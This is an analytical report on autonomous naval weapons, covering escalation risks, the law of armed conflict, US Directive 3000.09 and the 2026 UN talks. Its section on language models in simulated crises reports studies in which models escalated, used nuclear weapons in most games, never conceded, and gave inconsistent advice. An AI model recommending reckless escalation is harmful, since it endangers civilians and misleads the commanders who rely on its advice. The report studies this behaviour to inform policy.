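Two ships that each follow sensible rules can start a fight that neither captain wants. In a hypothetical example, both ships have orders to answer any threatening act with a slightly stronger one, and one ship's fire-control radar locks on to the other by mistake. If machines take two seconds over each response, the five moves from the radar lock to the first missile take ten seconds. If officers take 30 seconds over each response, they take two and a half minutes, and any officer could use that time to ask whether the radar lock was intentional. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the fear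 of such "flash wars".

The American research organisation RAND ran a war game for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players managed a conflict in which they could set their forces to different levels of autonomy. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve.

Using the automation settings as a signal is risky. A captain who switches to full automatic is warning the enemy that the ship may fire before anyone can prevent it. But the enemy cannot see a software setting and has to take the captain's word for it. If the enemy doesn't believe the warning, the ship may still fire automatically.

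RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because killing sailors commits both sides more deeply than sinking an empty boat. It expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A ship that turns away and switches off its radar may be trying to end the confrontation, but an automatic system will recognise this only if its designers anticipated it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan concludes that planners must now consider how humans and machines deter each other, and how machines deter other machines.

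A single wargame can reveal a chain of events that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show how likely it is. Players have no lives at stake, and someone has to decide how the imaginary machines behave. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues altered the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent autonomous vehicles in a land battle. Such a game can help officers explore how they would use these machines, but the designers wrote the machines' performance into the rules, so the results cannot establish how well they would fight.

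### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models, which can play hundreds of games in hours. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

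Human and machine judgement are difficult to compare fairly. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game about the Taiwan Strait in which a human team and an AI team played separately against people playing China. The China players responded to each team's decisions, so after a few turns the two teams may have been facing quite different crises.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

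GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only about one in six of its open-ended games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a navy that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave in an emergency.

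The game's rules also affected the results. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but two of these cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, to imitate accidents. Payne also assigned the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, so some of the recklessness came from the assigned roles.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even when Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red received an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms.

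League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than its goals. Their players described moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. Their result still suggests that an order as ordinary as "win this dispute" could affect a model's behaviour more than the weapons it controls. Running one model a thousand times would show precisely how it tends to behave, but not whether that behaviour is sound.

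*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It tested eight models on 151 written scenarios, about half of them on escalation, in many versions. Every question was asked five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, and nuclear threats and use together made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model.

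This conflicts less with Payne's 95% than it seems, because he counted whole games and they counted single answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions a turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Differences in the models, scenarios and instructions probably explain much of the remaining gap.

The wording of the questions also affected the results. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 10% when a model advised the United States and 31% when it advised North Korea in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by four to eight percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the other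 five.

The models' inconsistency might trouble a commander more. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so an officer who asked again might have received very different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

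Jensen and colleagues did not test people, so their results do not show whether officers would have been more consistent. The models had to pick from a fixed list in a single turn and could not ask for more information or consult an ally. When the researchers offered "none of the above" in a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

None of these studies tested ship defence. Managing a crisis between governments requires different information from deciding whether a radar track is an airliner, and Aegis and Phalanx make that decision by fixed rules, without a language model. In another of League and Dawson's experiments, a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. If a navy used a language model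 trained on accounts of past missile attacks, the model might make the same kind of mistake with an airliner that happened to approach from the wrong direction.

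## Law and negotiations on giving combat decisions to machines

The laws of war bind states and the people who fight for them, not computers. If a ship's computer fired on an airliner by mistake, those people would have to explain why they trusted it with the decision. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether that law is enough.

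### What the law asks of an attack at sea

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. An enemy warship always qualifies. A merchant ship normally does not, but it becomes a lawful target if, for example, it carries enemy troops or gathers intelligence for the enemy. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval war by lawyers and naval officers, lists these exceptions. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target, limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be a mistake.

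Distinction between military and civilian targets is in some ways easier for a machine at sea than in a city, because ships are large and radar signals often identify a warship. But a merchant ship's status can depend on what its crew is doing. A learned model might correctly classify the MV Behshad as a freighter but be unable to determine whether anyone aboard was sending targeting information to the Houthis.

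Proportionality is even harder to judge, because nobody has a formula for weighing a sunk frigate against a damaged ferry. A commander can do some of this weighing before launch by estimating the likely harm, for example when the weapon stays in water that merchant ships avoid and switches itself off after an hour. The estimate becomes less reliable as the weapon covers a larger area or operates for longer. The International Committee of the Red Cross raises this concern in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), warning that users probably will not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where.

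The law also forbids attacks on a ship that has surrendered and on sailors in the water. A warship traditionally surrenders by hauling down its flag and stopping. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise these signs and distinguish a surrendering ship from one that has only lost its engines. The Second Geneva Convention requires both sides to take all possible measures to find survivors after a battle. An uncrewed vessel may have no room for them, but it could at least report their position.

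Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Learned models complicate these reviews because a model may behave differently if engineers retrain it after lawyers have examined it.

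ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, to be completed within 10 days after reviewers receive the information they need. Ten days may be enough to review a gun with a new mounting, but it is enough for a learned model only if someone has already tested the model thoroughly.

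### Who answers for a machine's error

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a sailor or a program chose the target. It may still compensate victims without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down.

Holding an individual responsible is harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who activates a weapon in good faith has probably committed no crime if it malfunctions. Manufacturers have some protection too. Relatives of people who died on the airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) an American appeals court dismissed the case because it arose from combat.

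Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap. The Vincennes case shows that the gap can exist even when a captain gives the order, since no court convicted anyone for the shooting. A navy could reduce the gap by holding the officer who activates the system responsible for the result. That seems fair for Aegis doctrine but less fair for a learned model, which the officer cannot check, so the people who approved the model for service ought to share the blame.

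### Whether a vessel without a crew can be a warship

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry the marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Read literally, the last condition excludes the Seahawk, the uncrewed vessel in the Theodore Roosevelt's carrier group.

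Whether a drone legally counts as a warship matters less in peacetime, because other states must also respect the immunity of government vessels that are not warships. When China took an American underwater drone in December 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and did not need to show that it was a warship.

Whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship matters more in wartime, because the law has generally reserved the right to attack at sea to warships since states began to abolish privateering in 1856. An enemy could therefore argue that an uncrewed vessel has no right to launch missiles. One answer is that the vessel is a weapon belonging to the warship or shore base that controls it. This argument fits Ukraine's explosive boats, which work much like slow torpedoes, but it is harder to apply to a vessel that patrols for months, fires missiles and returns to port.

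American naval lawyers have often preferred to say that a crew can operate a warship from elsewhere. The purpose of Article 29 supports them, because the crew requirement ensures that disciplined people control the ship and answer to a government. But the vessel no longer serves that purpose if it loses its link to the crew and starts choosing its own targets. A remote crew might therefore make the Seahawk a warship while it can control the vessel, but not if the vessel fights by itself.

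### When a cyber operation is an attack

Breaking into a ship's computers can be a use of force, an attack, both or neither. The UN Charter restricts the **use of force** by one state against another, and a state usually needs a justification such as self-defence. In the law of war, an **attack** is an act of violence during an armed conflict, and it must comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

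The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, is the best-known attempt to apply these terms to computers. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one, and as an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or damage objects. The experts disagreed about whether disabling equipment without physically damaging it counts as an attack. Many thought it does if the owner would have to replace parts. France takes a broader view and can count even a temporary loss of service.

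| Effect on the ship | Use of force? | Attack, if there is a war? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies its files | No | No |
| Its satellite link fails for a day | Probably not | Possibly, on the French view |
| Its satellite terminal needs new parts | Disputed | Probably |
| Its engines stop for an hour in open water | Disputed | Disputed |
| Its steering fails in a channel and it runs aground | Probably | Yes |

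The harm from a cyberattack on an enemy ship depends on the ship's surroundings, so the applicable rules would depend on where the ship is and what its crew can still do. An autonomous cyber agent with access only to data inside a network may have no way to get this information.

A narrow definition of attack also gives civilian ships less protection. If cutting off a tanker's communications is not an attack, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not cover it, although other rules may.

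### The operation against the MV Behshad

American officials have not disclosed what their hackers did to the Behshad, the ship that Iran allegedly used to help the Houthis find targets, so outsiders lack the facts to judge whether the operation was legal. Just Security suggests that jamming the ship's transmissions, or deleting or changing its data, would probably not have been a use of force. False data could explain why the Houthis apparently attacked a cargo ship bound for Iran, although this is speculation. Permanently destroying equipment aboard might have been a use of force, but there was little sign in the news reports that this happened.

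Even if the operation was not a use of force, the United States might have violated Iran's rights over an Iranian-registered ship. Its best defence would be that the operation was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state uses to make another state obey the law. If Iran was unlawfully helping the Houthis attack merchant ships, cutting the link used to provide that help was a closely targeted response.

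Self-defence would be harder to establish. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support did not amount to an armed attack, which would allow a state to use force in self-defence. Providing live targeting data for a missile contributes much more directly to a strike than supplying rifles does, so a court might see it differently.

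The officials weakened the American case by also calling the operation part of the response to a drone attack in Jordan that had killed three US service members. Militias in Iraq carried out that attack, and Just Security says that force against the Behshad could not have been lawful self-defence against it. Retaliation would not justify a countermeasure either. On the reported facts, the operation was probably lawful if it interrupted the ship's communications temporarily, but the United States would have had great difficulty justifying permanent damage.

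### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer may exercise this judgment hours before the weapon fires, by choosing where it goes or what conditions must hold before it fires. The directive doesn't require someone to approve every shot, though people often think it does.

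Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, was the Pentagon official who explained the 2023 update. He said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The wording is loose for a good reason, since a gun that shoots at missiles needs less supervision than a drone that hunts for ships. But the looseness also makes it almost impossible for an outsider to show that a weapon violates the policy. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but considered the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

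Under the more demanding detailed requirements, a weapon must work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts to it. If it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from an operator. Its controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand, a requirement that the equipment aboard the Vincennes might not have met.

Unless an exception applies, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The under secretary for research must also approve formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve entry into service. A modified weapon needs new approvals if, for instance, its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from those the officials reviewed.

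The exceptions cover much of what navies already do. A system does not need the senior review if it defends a crewed ship against urgent or massed attacks, targets equipment rather than people, and has an operator supervising it. Phalanx and the automatic modes of Aegis qualify when they fire at missiles. Crewed aircraft are harder to classify because they are equipment with people inside.

The 2023 text added a similar exception for defending uncrewed vessels. This exception also requires an operator's supervision, so it should not cover a vessel that keeps firing after jamming has cut it off from its operator. An autonomous weapon that works without supervision would need the senior review, unless it used only non-lethal means such as jamming.

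It is hard to judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon said little about how it was carrying them out.

The directive may also be about to change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September and called for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked in a letter to Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an enemy could deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to turn an American ally against hosting US forces. The revision was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 version remains the latest public text, but an unpublished replacement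 may exist.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. Under the doctrine, AI is expected to begin some actions while people monitor it, and the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx does select and strike targets by itself when a crew leaves it in automatic mode, so the official's statement is true only if "AI" excludes weapons that follow fixed rules.

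### A ship's gun and its cyber agent

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". If a destroyer carried both an automatic gun and an agent that hacked enemy ships, the standard of appropriate human judgement would apply only to the gun. The agent's developers would not need the senior review.

Cyber agents would still be subject to the laws of war in any operation that counts as an attack, and American offensive cyber operations have their own approval process, much of it secret. The directive requires the makers of an autonomous gun to protect it against hackers. The public cannot tell whether the secret rules for cyber agents are as strict as the directive's rules for guns.

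The directive may treat two radio attacks differently even though both would leave the enemy crew with a blank radar screen. If an automatic transmitter jams the radar, the directive probably covers it as a weapon that uses non-lethal force against equipment, though it exempts such weapons from the senior review. If the same antenna sends a signal that crashes the radar's software, the transmitter may count as a cyberspace capability, which the directive does not cover.

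Separate rules for cyber defence make sense because three senior officials could hardly review every program that quarantines a suspicious file. The exclusion is much harder to justify for an agent that can disable another ship's steering. If the Pentagon judged systems by their likely effects, it could exempt the file scanner and review that agent as carefully as it would a missile.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although software may now select targets long before any weapon launches. Under that definition, a targeting program could escape the review because a person eventually launches the weapon.

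Other governments draw the lines differently. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, and it promises "context-appropriate human involvement". Yet Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx, which in automatic mode would count as an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Britain has also ratified the 1977 protocol, so its weapons reviews are a treaty obligation. China has proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start. A weapon with an off switch would therefore fall outside the ban, even if the crew would never have time to use the switch.

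### The dispute over AI contracts

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic quarrelled over whether a supplier could set its own limits on military use of its AI. In January Hegseth ordered the department to seek AI contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, although they might eventually be vital to national defence.

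Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

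OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Trump's order. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, but a clause that OpenAI published barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The clause may prohibit little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. The published terms cited the directive by its January 2023 date. If that date does not tie the clause to the 2023 text, a looser directive could weaken the clause further. Anthropic's restriction would not have depended on Pentagon policy.

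Both sides had a reasonable point. An elected government should decide how to defend the country, but the company that built a model may know better than its customer where the model fails. The dispute was about general-purpose models and did not affect the fixed rules in Aegis and Phalanx.

### The arguments over delegation

Speed is the strongest argument for letting machines decide. A crew may have 31 seconds to respond to a fast sea-skimming missile, and a large attack leaves less time for each target. In a hypothetical attack, 20 such missiles cross the horizon together and an officer needs five seconds to approve each target. The officer has approved only six by the time the missiles arrive. Opponents can answer that the officer could approve the whole defence at once. This would leave an important decision to a human, but opponents would be conceding that the machine must choose the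 individual targets.

Speed matters much less when a ship is deciding whether to start an attack. The target may be hours away, so an officer usually loses little by taking ten minutes to confirm it is a warship. Supporters of delegation reply that the target may escape or fire first. Sometimes it will, but commanders have long accepted that risk to know what they are shooting at.

A separate argument for autonomy in uncrewed vessels is that jamming can cut them off from their human operators. The best counterargument is that an enemy could then choose when human control ended by jamming the link.

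Machines may also be more consistent than a frightened crew like that of the Vincennes. But a faulty model installed across a fleet could make the same mistake on every ship, whereas a confused officer endangers only the targets of one.

The Red Cross worries most about the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. It contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is predictable, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, told NPR that these systems do not understand context as people do and may misidentify targets, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Defenders of the weapons can reply that people are unpredictable too, and that nobody can test an officer ten thousand times before a battle. This argument works for conditions that testers can reproduce, but an enemy will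 look for conditions they did not reproduce.

Autonomous weapons might also make war more likely. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren't science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reports that military planners want to keep their own soldiers out of danger, while critics fear that leaders who risk fewer soldiers will fight more readily. Two automatic systems could also escalate a minor incident before either captain understood it. A system that shoots only at incoming missiles carries less of this risk because it cannot fire the first shot unless it makes a mistake.

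The moral objection is that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies, however accurate it is. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic argued in 2021 that robots lack the compassion and mercy needed to treat people humanely. Someone who gives more weight to the number of deaths might reply that the victims would prefer an accurate machine to a careless officer. Officers may also feel little compassion for an enemy crew they see only as a symbol on a screen. Even so, an officer can refuse an order, or notice that a ship has turned away and let it go, and a navy that delegates the decision gives up that possibility. If machines killed far fewer civilians, opponents would have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision with a human.

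These arguments do not have the same force for everything a warship does.

Automation is easiest to justify for defence against missiles, because missiles carry no people, the crew has little time to react, and the crew can limit when and where the system fires. The main danger is that the system could hit an aircraft, so the crew should use the automatic mode only for serious attacks and be able to stop it.

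A navy would need far better evidence than any now public to justify letting a machine decide to attack a crewed ship. Such an attack may kill hundreds of sailors, and there is usually time for a person to decide. The machine would also have to recognise a surrender and avoid attacking merchant ships.

Mistakes in cyber defence can often be undone, so a captain can reasonably approve minor steps in advance, but not stopping the engines or striking back. An agent that pursued an intruder through a satellite company's network could cut off dozens of civilian ships that use the same company, so a navy should treat the decision to pursue more like firing a missile than like removing malware from a computer.

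### The negotiations of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. The report set out elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether the agreement should be binding. The ICRC had urged the group to adopt the draft, which it considered a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

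In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the Red Cross said 163 states supported the call. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that a year earlier the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a milder text that asked states to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly then passed that text with 164 votes. Support therefore held up as the request became stronger, but the latest vote does not oblige any state to negotiate.

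The convention's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They said these weapons were already in use. Experts cited by the German news agency DPA saw no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since automatic ship defences have fired for decades without a person approving each engagement.

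The United States preferred non-binding guidelines, which it proposed to draft over five years, according to IBTimes UK. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law regulated the weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, a Russian-language account of reporting by The Guardian. Russia also held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent of binding commitments.

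Reports differ on what France and Germany wanted. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Insider says that they, like Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, wanted only a political document. Both accounts are second-hand, and either government may have changed its position during the week.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press. This is fewer than the 163 that backed the committee's resolution, partly because many UN members do not belong to the convention. A state can also vote for negotiations in New York without committing to a particular treaty.

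The Red Cross asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. A gun that fires at missiles by fixed rules would probably remain legal under a treaty with these terms. The status of a weapon that hunts crewed warships is less clear, because it targets a ship but kills the people aboard. The effect on navies would depend heavily on the restrictions, such as limits on where and how long a weapon could operate.

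The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will then recommend its legal form. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had missed a chance to begin negotiating one.

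The compromise commits states to more than another discussion, but it postpones the main disagreement until 2028, when any party to the convention can still block a treaty. Anews notes that campaigners have identified the General Assembly as an alternative because states there can act by majority vote. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines also went outside the convention to avoid its consensus rule, and in 1997 they completed a treaty that most countries have since joined, though the United States, Russia and China have not. If the American and Chinese governments also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the navies that have invested most in large uncrewed vessels.
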